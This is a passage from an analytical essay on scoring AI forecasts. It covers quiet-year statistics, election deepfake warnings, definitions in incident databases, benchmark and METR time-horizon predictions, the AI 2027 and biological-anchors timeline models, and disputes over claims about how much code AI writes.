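Passing a few of these tests would not validate a whole model. A small trial could easily miss a 50% error in one factor, but if five factors are each 50% too high, their product is about 7.6 times the correct value. Some components cannot be tested this way, since nobody can recruit a state's best hackers and assign half of them to work without AI. A trial also measures only the systems that exist when it runs. The biology trial used language models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best available, so its results show more about how good the forecasts were than about the current risk.

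### What quiet years can show

People sometimes treat the absence of an AI-enabled catastrophe as a test that the more alarming models have failed. How much it shows depends on the rate a model predicts. The simplest assumption, which Carpenter and colleagues also start from, is that catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate. If that rate is r per year, then

P(no events in T years) = e^(−rT)

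For three years without an event, this gives:

| Average rate | Chance of three quiet years |
|---|---|
| 1% a year | 97% |
| 10% a year | 74% |
| 30% a year | 41% |
| One a year | 5% |

At a 95% confidence level, three years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about one a year. They also do little to separate the lower rates. The likelihood ratio for an annual rate of 1% against 10% is 0.97/0.74, or about 1.3, so someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give the lower rate a probability of 57%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favor would take 33 years without a catastrophe.

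Murray and colleagues correctly note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the annual risk, but the bound is loose. Thirty years without an attack would still allow a rate of 10% a year at 95% confidence, and most of those years would provide no evidence about attackers with capable AI. The record therefore doesn't rule out a model that puts the annual risk at 10%, and it gives very little support to one that puts it at 1%.

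If the risk is growing, past years provide even less evidence. Suppose a model has annual incident rates of 1%, 3% and 9% for the last three years and 27% for the next. The three past rates add up to 0.13, which implies an 88% chance of no incidents in that period. A model with a constant 1% rate implies a 97% chance. Three years without an incident therefore barely distinguish the two models, although their rates for the coming year differ by a factor of 27.

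An absence of recorded incidents is much more informative about common harms than about rare ones. A year with no ransom payments would refute a model that predicts 60 a year, provided that someone would have noticed the payments. With AI-enabled attacks, this condition often isn't met. Jackson and colleagues note that public registers of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. The absence of AI-enabled attacks from an incident database may therefore mean only that nobody collected the information. Jackson and colleagues also expect attacks made without AI to become harder to identify, which will leave modellers without a current baseline.

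### The warnings about election deepfakes

Many warnings about AI give no rate. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which nearly 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Its report drew attention to AI-generated content and to the elections due in dozens of countries. That month, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Neil Johnson and colleagues at George Washington University were more specific than most, predicting that malicious actors would be using AI daily by mid-2024.

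Later counts were low, although each had its own rules for what to include. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 27 AI-generated items that went viral during that summer's British, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections collected by the magazine *WIRED*. They found no intention to deceive in 39 of them, and thought people could have produced most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

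Whether the warnings failed depends on what they predicted. Deepfakes did appear, and Johnson and colleagues' prediction came true if any malicious use of AI counts. These counts do not support the stronger fear that a flood of fakes would decide elections. The best-known warnings included no expected number of cases, so their authors could accept almost any count as consistent with them.

The obvious defence of the warnings is that people acted on them. In February 2024, twenty technology companies promised to act against deceptive election content, and American regulators declared that existing law banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited automated calls. The regulators later fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million. Meta reported that its image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of the candidates in the month before the US election. If the warnings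 had worked, we would expect this same combination of early incidents, a quick response and little eventual harm.

Restrictions on AI tools may have kept the numbers down, but this defence needs its own evidence. If it is right, deceptive fakes should have been more common where people could easily use unrestricted tools. The requests Meta refused show that many people wanted such pictures, but some will have wanted them as jokes, and other image generators were available. Kapoor and Narayanan's findings also count against the defence, because restricting AI does little to stop people who can deceive voters just as well without it. Prevention may explain part of the low count, but probably not most of it.

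Before the 2024 elections, nobody had said how many deepfakes to expect with safeguards and how many without. Without those two numbers, people can claim that safeguards prevented the deepfakes whether the warning worked or was wrong from the start. Climate scientists could defend Hansen's 1988 projection better because they could check its assumed emissions against measurements.

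## How the definition of an event changes the score

Suppose a forecaster said in January 2024 that there was a 30% chance a deepfake would disrupt an election that year. If "disrupt" means changing the result, the counts published since then contain no example, so the event did not happen and the Brier score is 0.3² = 0.09. If it means using a cloned voice to tell voters to stay home, the New Hampshire phone calls qualify, and the score is 0.7² = 0.49. A second forecaster who said 80% would score 0.64 on the first definition and 0.04 on the second. Lower scores are better, so which forecaster did better depends on the definition.

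The definition of an event often changes for innocent reasons, as when a database adds late reports, someone fixes a benchmark, or a speaker explains what a loose remark meant. These changes affect the score just as deliberate ones would.

### What an incident count includes

The AI Incident Database, a public archive built mostly from news reports, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. The OECD, which runs its own monitor, uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls events that could plausibly have led to harm "hazards". A driverless car that narrowly misses a pedestrian is an incident under the first definition and a hazard under the second. Editors also have to decide whether to count a gang's use of one cloned voice on 500 victims as one incident or 500.

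Both collections depend on what journalists choose to cover. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents. Stanford University's AI Index, which charts the AI Incident Database's yearly totals, warned in 2024 that earlier incidents may be underreported because tracking improves as awareness grows.

The Index's 2024 edition gave 123 incidents for 2023. The 2025 edition gave 233 for 2024 and reported a rise of 56.4%, which implies that the count for 2023 had grown to 149. Comparing the first count published for each year gives a rise of 89%. Whether a forecast that incidents would rise by at least 75% was correct therefore depends on which count for 2023 is used.

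A change in reporting effort can produce a trend by itself. If 1,000 incidents happen every year and editors find 10% of them in the first year and 15% in the second, the recorded total rises by half. Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two catches, and the same method can be applied to databases. If one database holds 100 incidents, another holds 80, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 100 × 80 / 20 = 400. But this assumes the two searches are independent. Databases compiled from the same newspapers share more incidents than independent ones would, which makes the estimate too low. A forecaster would do better to pick events that almost always get reported, such as deaths, or to have the same people search the same sources every year.

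### Categories with room for everything

A model that sorts events can seem to pass a test because its categories are broad. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, divides AI threats into nine domains meant to supply inputs for financial risk models. Huwyler calls the taxonomy "empirically validated" because all 133 incidents reviewed from the AI Incident Database fitted into it. Misuse accounted for 81 of them, unreliable outputs for 36, supply-chain attacks for seven, and the other six domains together for nine.

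It is hard to see how an incident could have failed to fit the taxonomy. The misuse domain covers any use of AI for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes", and most other incidents involve a system producing something wrong. A taxonomy with two domains, "somebody misused AI" and "something else went wrong", would also have classified 100% of the incidents. Since a good taxonomy and a useless one would both achieve this result, its likelihood ratio is about 1.

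The proportions could have provided a test, but Huwyler did not predict them. The paper's methods section describes incidents from 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures. Its results section covers 30 May to 17 November 2025 and puts misuse far ahead. Huwyler attributes the low counts for bias and for drift (models getting worse as the world changes) to reporting bias, because companies often don't disclose such failures. That is plausible, but the paper also treats the high count for misuse as fitting the spread of generative AI, so almost any set of proportions would have had an explanation. Huwyler had also used the same database to help decide which specific threats to prioritise within each domain.

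To give the taxonomy a test it could fail, researchers could freeze the definitions and have two people separately classify the next 133 incidents. If both assigned domains at random in the proportions Huwyler found, they would agree about 45% of the time (0.61² + 0.27² + 0.05², plus a little for the rest). Agreement would have to be well above that to show that the categories have definite meanings.

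### A different test under the same name

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, forecast that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks, by mid-2025. Six months later, the forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* compared this with the 62% that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored at the end of September and called the forecast remarkably accurate. A reader then pointed out that the 62% came from OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark. The post's author added a correction but argued that the two versions could be treated as interchangeable, since skilled people score around 70% on both.

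Two older systems had scores on both versions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 28% on the original and 36% on the new one, while OpenAI's Operator scored 38% and 31%. If Sonnet 4.5's score shifted as Sonnet 3.7's did, its 62% on the new version would correspond to about 54% on the original, well short of the target. Using Operator's shift instead gives about 69%, which beats the target. Two systems are far too few to choose between these conversions. The critic first estimated that the best score on the original was about 56%, but withdrew the claim that progress was obviously too slow after learning that scores had moved in both directions.

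On 3 October a system built on GPT-5 reached 70% on the new version by making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them. The forecast did not specify how many attempts an agent could make.

People who grade forecasts can also write a rule that measures something other than what was predicted. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this forecast as missed because its rule required AI to have displaced radiologists by about 2021, and the number of radiologists grew. The rule is defensible, since Hinton had also said that people should stop training radiologists. But headcount measures demand for radiologists, and a machine could read scans better than they do without putting any of them out of work.

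METR also changed its measure when it expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, but it re-estimated the time horizons of many of the old systems on the new set. For the period since 2023, the estimated doubling time of these horizons was about 165 days on the old set and about 131 on the new one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the doubling time has shortened from seven months to four. Some of that acceleration comes from the change in tasks, since the old set gave about five and a half months.

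A revised measurement can reverse a verdict. In March 2026, METR lowered its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. A forecast that some AI system released by the end of February would reach 12 hours would have resolved yes on the first figure, but Opus 4.6 falls one minute short on the second. Because METR published both figures, a grader can report both verdicts, which the graders of the OSWorld forecast could not do.

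### "90 percent of the code"

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked about AI and jobs. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". He did not say whose code he meant or what counted as code. Since he was talking about programming as an occupation, most listeners would have assumed he meant the code of programmers in general.

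The six months ended in September 2025. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* reports that in that month Amodei said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Soon afterwards he told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. Asked whether this meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. The claim had narrowed from code in general to the code of some teams at one company.

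Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, graded the forecast charitably by applying it only to Anthropic. It counted roughly the code that staff merge into shared codebases, leaving out training data and most single-use scripts. By that definition, it estimated, partly from private conversations, that AI wrote about 50% of the code. Counting every useful script would bring the share much closer to 90%. TechSpot reports Google's figures for its own code, which allow a comparison beyond Anthropic.

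| Whose code | What counts | AI's share in late 2025 | The forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Everything useful, including scripts run once | Nearer 90% than 50% | About right |
| Anthropic's | Lines merged into shared code | About 50% | Wrong |
| Google's | Google's own measure | 50% | Wrong |

Redwood suggests reading Amodei's words as a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. His Brier score is then 0.12 on the first row, if that counts as a success, and 0.42 on either of the others.

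Later figures for the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude are higher but no easier to compare. In January 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). In May the company measured more than 80%, but the lower figure reflects a narrower definition rather than a fall in the share. Anthropic explains that its leaders' estimates include scripts and experimental code, whereas the May figure covers only lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. It considers the May figure conservative, partly because the remaining lines include code generated automatically by other software. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) gives the share for September 2026 as more than 90%. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) links that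 figure to the company's stock-market filing.

If the September figure counts roughly what the May figure did, the forecast came true at Anthropic by a strict measure about a year after its window closed. AI Forecast Ledger still lists it as missed, which is right for a forecast with a deadline. Others now judge it more generously. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post by someone who had saved the quotation expecting to laugh at it a year later, concludes that Amodei was wrong only in that his remarks were "too facile". Amodei deserves some credit for the direction of his forecast, because the share rose far faster than many people expected, but he had also given a date.

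Critics can also change the definition of an event. In an online discussion titled *Dario Amodei*, one grader ruled the forecast false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines of code is not a relevant measure. Another participant replied that lines are a fairly natural way to measure the amount of code, and probably what Amodei had in mind.

The grader was still partly right about what the percentage can show. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800. If Claude writes 80% of them, 640 lines come from Claude and 160 from elsewhere, which is more than the old total. So the share rose mainly because Claude added a lot of code, some of which nobody would otherwise have written. In a survey of its staff, Anthropic found that 27%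 of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. A measure of autonomy gives a different result. iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude takes part in more than 90% of the company's research and development, but reaches the level of autonomy that Anthropic calls AL4 in only 26% of tasks.

### A question that kept its wording

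Fixed wording prevents all of this, but it can leave a forecast measuring something people no longer care about. In 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus asked when a "weakly general" AI system would first be announced. A single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to
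- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

At the time, these tasks looked like a reasonable sample of what a general system should be able to do. The language models that followed soon did well at the exam and the puzzles, and many people stopped regarding either as a sign of general intelligence. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger still listed "Weakly-general AI" as pending, even though Claude was by then writing most of Anthropic's production code. Part of the delay may have little to do with ability, because companies have no strong reason to train a main language model on an old video game and document the result.

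Even these criteria need some interpretation. The Loebner Prize has not run since 2019. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but whether five minutes is enough depends on what "of the kind" means. Metaculus also has a question with harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test and the assembly of a model car. Adding a question is better than rewriting the old one, because each existing forecast stays tied to the definition its author had in mind. However, readers then see two dates for "general AI" and may quote whichever they like.

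Someone other than the forecaster can also make a vague forecast more specific before it comes due. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this forecast a more specific reading while the outcome was still unknown. Redwood did not expect the forecast to come true, so Anthropic might dispute that reading, but Redwood could not have fitted it to the result. Forecasters who write their own criteria can still be unsure how to score the result. Planned Obsolescence had predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, decided during the year that this prediction had clearly failed, and then found the case more ambiguous.

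### Scoring under both definitions

There are good reasons to revise a definition. The original OSWorld contained bugs, and a forecaster should not get a lower score because a test rejected correct answers. METR's March correction removed a real mistake. A database that excluded late reports would be less accurate. But whoever revises a definition usually knows by then which forecasts the change will help.

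The simplest remedy is to publish the score under both definitions and use the original one to settle any bet or ranking. The naive benchmark also has to be rescored under both. For the 30% deepfake forecast, suppose past elections suggest a 5% chance of the narrow event and a 60% chance of the broad one.

| Definition used | Forecast's score | Benchmark's score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow for both | 0.09 | 0.0025 | −35 |
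| Broad for both | 0.49 | 0.16 | −2.1 |
| Narrow for the forecast, broad for the benchmark | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

The forecast scores worse than the benchmark under either definition and appears to beat it only when someone mixes the two. Averaging the forecast's two scores would give 0.29, which doesn't measure its accuracy on either event. The argument over wording matters only if the two definitions lead to different verdicts, and in that case the forecast was too vague to grade.

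### Numbers written into law

Legislators sometimes set a threshold before any disaster has happened. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which an advanced AI model would "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Jackson and colleagues note that the law, like the EU's Code of Practice, largely leaves the method of risk assessment open. Its figures still give forecasters a threshold they can't change after a disaster. But because the law defines a risk, a forecaster has to restate it as an event with a date.

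Some of the wording would still be open to dispute. Suppose an AI system acting without human supervision carries out 1,000 cyberattacks that cost $2 million each. The total is $2 billion, but each attack is far below the threshold, so the campaign would count only if a court treated it as one incident. If a criminal gang had directed the same attacks with AI as its assistant, they would probably not count, because the law's clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct with no meaningful human oversight.

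If a chemical attack kills 60 people, investigators can establish the number of deaths fairly quickly. If the attackers had consulted both a language model and a trained chemist, it is harder to determine whether the model contributed materially, because that depends on what the attackers would have managed without it. The law excludes information that was already publicly available in a similar form, so investigators would also have to work out which of the model's answers the attackers could have found elsewhere.

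For common harms, a forecaster can estimate how many cases are due to AI without judging each one. If AI doubles the success rate of a certain kind of attack and the number of attempts stays the same, then half of the successful attacks would have failed without it, although nobody can say which half. Epidemiologists reason this way about smoking and lung cancer. If a forecast predicts 200 successful attacks, 100 of them due to AI, police records are enough to score the total, but scoring the 100 requires a separate estimate of how often the attacks succeed without AI. The forecaster should name the source of that estimate in the resolution criteria, so that nobody can adjust the estimate to fit the total afterwards.

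## Backtests of capability trends and timeline models

A forecast of a benchmark score leaves less room for dispute than a warning about deepfakes, because the score is a number with a date. Researchers can also run a forecasting method on past AI systems and measure its errors. Their main problem is a lack of data. Only a few systems have ever held the record on any given benchmark, and curves that lead to very different forecasts can pass close to the same few points.

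### Three expanding windows

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six forecasting methods on 38 language models. They divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, fitted each method to the oldest group, and predicted the scores of the next. They then repeated this twice, each time adding the next-oldest group to the data used for fitting. Economists use the same expanding-window method on exchange rates, but with dozens of steps rather than three.

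Before testing whole methods, they checked how well four quantities predict a model's scores on six written benchmarks. For each quantity x they fitted an S-shaped curve,

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

and measured its typical (root-mean-square) error on the later models. Scores run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.068 is about seven percentage points.

| Predictor | What it is | Error |
|---|---|---|
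| PC-1 | One number that summarises a model's scores on the other benchmarks | 0.068 |
| Elo | A rating based on users' choices between two models' answers | 0.080 |
| Compute | The amount used in training, on a log scale | 0.102 |
| Release date | The day the model became public | 0.146 |

Pimpale and colleagues left the target benchmark out of PC-1 and calculated PC-1 for each date using only models released by then. Skipping the equivalent of the second step made cay look so good at predicting the stock market.

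These errors still make the methods look more accurate than they are, because each curve receives the later model's actual Elo rating, which a forecaster could not know before the model's release. The full test therefore uses a straight line to predict the best rating available on a given date, then converts that rating into a score. It also grades only frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model.

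| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date was the worst predictor for models in general, because companies keep releasing small, cheap ones, but it works well for models that set new records.

The lowest error, 0.082, is the best of six results that are each based on a handful of frontier models, so its lead may be partly luck. Some of the test windows lasted only two months, and the six methods did not include a naive benchmark, such as assuming that the record stays where it is. Pimpale and colleagues then used the Elo method, which had the second-lowest error, because nearly every public model has an Elo rating.

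### Their forecasts for January 2026

They used it in February 2025 to forecast scores on benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They made two versions of each forecast, one for a simple agent set-up and one for the best published set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with the simple set-up and 62% with the best public one.

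For January 2026, they forecast 87% on SWE-bench Verified with the best set-up (their paper also gives the figure as 85%). Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, close to the best result published by then. The 87% forecast was about six points too high, which is a respectable miss. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the record at about 64% in April 2025, so a forecast of no change from that date would have missed by about 17 points.

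The other forecasts were less accurate. With the simple set-up, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 54%, but the benchmark's leaderboard showed about 74% for the best models running in a minimal agent. On Cybench, the set of hacking tasks SaferAI uses as an indicator, the forecast for the best set-up was 66%, and Anthropic reported about 82% for Opus 4.5. The typical error across these three forecasts is about 15 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest.

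The forecasts were likely to be somewhat less accurate than the backtest, because they looked eleven months ahead on agent tasks, while the backtest looked only a few months ahead on written questions. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that the forecasts might be too conservative, because most of the data came from before companies trained models to reason at length. Two of the three forecasts that missed were too conservative.

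They also forecast when scores would pass a given level. Their best guess for 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, and Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview that April. The forecast was very close, but OpenAI had by then stopped reporting the benchmark, partly because models seemed to have seen some of the solutions in training. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they expected AI to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that few outcomes could count against it.

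### An exponential and its rival

Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to METR's time-horizon data by drawing a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which implies a constant doubling time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fits a sigmoid to 15 record-setting systems from the same data. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that steepens until its inflection point, then flattens towards a ceiling. The fitted curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

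The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons in minutes, the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues compared the curves on errors in the horizon itself, and the sigmoid minimises the squares of those errors. METR's line instead minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so the gap is not decisive evidence for the sigmoid.

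Two possible errors show how much this matters:

| Error | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Giving GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes instead of 4 | 16 | 0.48 |
| Giving GPT-5 a horizon of 146 minutes instead of 137 | 81 | 0.004 |

When errors are measured in minutes, the small percentage error on GPT-5 counts five times as much as getting GPT-4 wrong by a factor of two, though it hardly counts on a log scale. A curve fitted to minutes rather than their logarithms will therefore stay close to the last few systems but can be very wrong, in percentage terms, about the early ones.

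Another result in the same paper confirms that the choice of target matters. Ge and colleagues also built a model that multiplies a base capability by a bonus for reasoning, and tried it with exponential growth in both. With the bonus set to zero, this model becomes METR's curve, so it would fit at least as well as METR's if both were fitted to the same target. But its error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks.

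Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair, note that it is in-sample, and say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

Their sigmoid still implies a forecast, and it failed quickly. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for this curve is in early June 2025. METR measured 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July, so the curve must have been at about 100 minutes in early June and its ceiling must be about 200 minutes, or three hours and twenty minutes. METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results in December 2025, with a horizon of about five hours, but it is not among the 15 systems in the fit.

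The version of their two-part model with a sigmoid for each part has lasted longer. It puts the inflection point for base capability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Its overall curve stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off. The 16-hour limit on METR's older tasks makes this hard to test.

METR still fits an exponential trend, and in November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. These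 results are evidence against a general plateau in mid-2026, but progress could still be slower where success is hard to check.

METR rejects a sigmoid because growth shows no sign of slowing and because the early part of the curve gives very little information about the ceiling. When a pure exponential reaches one hour, a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 hours and one with a ceiling of 10,000 hours are both still within 1% of it. No set of measurements is precise enough to tell them apart at that point. For comparison, METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

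The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would also affect the doubling time.

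A steady doubling time need not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

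### A curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027* came with a timelines model that estimated when AI would outperform the best human programmers. One version extended METR's time horizons into the future. It allowed for several patterns of growth and gave a lot of weight to one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes D months, then n doublings take

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10D × (1 − 0.9^n)

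However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 10D. With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2025, objected that this curve makes the starting data almost irrelevant. Suppose the target is a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. Reaching it from a one-hour horizon takes 11 doublings, or 34 months on this curve. Reaching it from a one-minute horizon takes 17 doublings, or 42 months. A starting horizon 60 times shorter therefore delays the result by only eight months, whereas the delay would be 30 months with a constant five-month doubling time.

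The critique also extended the curve back in time and found that it was a poor match for METR's results for older systems. It pointed out that a widely shared graph showed a different curve from the one in the model's code.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of the model, accepted some of the errors but defended the shape of the curve on other grounds. He argued that if AI will eventually handle tasks of any length that people can, its horizon must become infinite at some point, which can't happen with a constant doubling time. He also argued that someone who can do a one-year project may need few new skills to do a two-year one.

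These are reasons to take accelerating growth seriously. But they don't show when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and a 10% reduction per doubling was a guess. A reader who saw the curve drawn through METR's points could easily have thought the points supported it.

The published curve showed a horizon of four hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2025. METR measured 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August, and a comment collected by tdo called this strong evidence against the curve. No model released that year came near four hours. The timelines model also included slower patterns, so the miss is stronger evidence against the accelerating curve than against the model as a whole.

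In December 2025 the group replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI speeds up AI research. The new model's forecast for fully automated coding was several years later, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

The new model missed in the other direction. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

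Lifland and colleagues deserve credit for publishing that figure, because it lets anyone see how badly the model did. If a rival model had given the same event a 40% chance, the result would favour the rival by at least ten to one.

Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated histories in which the speed-up in November 2026 was 1.7. In these, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers is February 2027. This would be ordinary Bayesian updating if the model's structure were right and the 1.7 were exact, but neither is safe to assume. An observation that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence that something in the model is wrong, and the remaining histories come from extreme settings of the model. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model predicted slower progress.

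The filtered model's first test will be the next estimate of the speed-up. The group also used several simpler extrapolations, which put the same milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the group's members now expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning later. If so, a model that attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI doing research will predict too much further acceleration.

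A forecast of time horizons can also be accurate on METR's tasks but a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared forecasts with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively. Much of the gap comes from measuring different things, since the companies' tasks are messier than METR's. The gap matters less when grading a forecast of METR's results than when using it to predict how much research AI can automate.

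### Biological anchors

An older timelines model went wrong for a reason that is easier to locate. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone would be able to afford the training of "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra compared the required computation with biological quantities, such as the processing a brain does over a lifetime or the computation performed by evolution. The amount available in a given year was

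effective computation = spending × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

The model's median date was around 2050, which most people who follow AI now consider much too late. In a 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander concluded that the model's assumptions about spending and the price of computation had held up well, and that the serious error was in its estimate of algorithmic progress.

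Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the halving time for language models was about eight months. Over ten years, algorithms become 16 times as efficient if the computation needed halves every two and a half years, and about 33,000 times as efficient if it halves every eight months. That difference, a factor of about 2,000, is enough to move a forecast by many years even when the other two inputs are right.

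Cotra listed these inputs in 2020, so correcting them is as fair as it was for Hansen's projection. But climate scientists could also check how strongly the planet responds to emissions, whereas no one can check how much computation transformative AI requires until such a system exists. The two good inputs show that Cotra understood the market for computation, but not that brains or evolution are a good guide to what AI needs.

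Cotra later moved the median to about 2040, and the forecasts for 2026 also turned out too cautious. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. On 5 March, Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this already looked too low, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

The 12-hour figure alone was weak evidence for such a large change. Starting from Opus 4.5's five hours in November, a seven-month doubling time gives 6.4 hours by early February and a four-month doubling time gives 7.7. Both are inside METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, and that agents elsewhere had completed well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

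### A break in the loss trend

Time horizons depend on a limited set of tasks, and the best systems can now do most of them. Pretraining loss does not appear to be near a similar limit. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text one small piece at a time. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would score 0.51.

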